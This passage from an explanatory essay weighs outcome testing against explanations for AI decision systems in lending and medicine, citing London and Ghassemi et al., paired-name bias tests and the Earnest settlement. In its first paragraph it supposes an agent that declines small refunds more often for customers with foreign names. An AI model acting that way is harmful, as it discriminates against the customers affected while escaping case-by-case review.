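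Matching effort to risk has a weakness, because the organisation usually decides for itself what counts as risky. A bank saves money each time it labels a model unimportant, and under the new American guidance, supervisors will not criticise banks merely for departing from it. Harm can also build up across many small decisions. If the agent declined £15 refunds more often for customers with foreign names, no single case would be serious enough for review, but thousands of people would have suffered discrimination. A lender that grades its decisions by risk therefore has to test the low-risk ones as a group.

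### Are good results enough?

Some researchers would make such tests the main safeguard. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they could see that it did. Some treatments based on plausible theories, however, have proved useless or harmful. London concludes that demanding an explanation can leave patients with less accurate systems and give doctors false confidence, and that regulators should ask for careful proof that a system works for a specific use.

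Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar view in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They discuss heat maps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most affected a model's output. A doctor can see that the model relied on a patch of lung, but not whether it detected disease there or something irrelevant, and will tend to assume it detected disease. They recommend testing models thoroughly on different groups of patients instead of explaining outputs for individual patients, though they think explanations can help developers find faults in a model.

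The evidence from business decisions largely supports them. Explanations did little to help people catch wrong advice, and only tests with paired résumés exposed the bias in hiring. Testing is also cheap. For about $125, the lender could run the final step of 1,300 past disputes with two different names on each file, which would measure any difference in approval rates to within about three percentage points. The Earnest settlement relies heavily on such tests, requiring the company to test its lending models for discrimination every year and after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee.

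But good average results don't help an applicant whose income the lender entered wrongly. She needs to know what information the model received and how it affected her score, and in the EU she has a legal right to an explanation. The comparison with medicine is also weaker for lending, because a doctor and a patient both want the patient to recover, whereas a lender can profit from a model that treats some applicants unfairly.

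Outcomes are also harder to observe in lending. A hospital can follow up its patients, but a lender doesn't normally learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could estimate this by approving 500 of them at random. If a fifth defaulted, it would lose about $250,000, less the interest from those who repaid. Without such an experiment, tests can show whether the model treats similar applicants alike, but not how many applicants it refuses who would have repaid.
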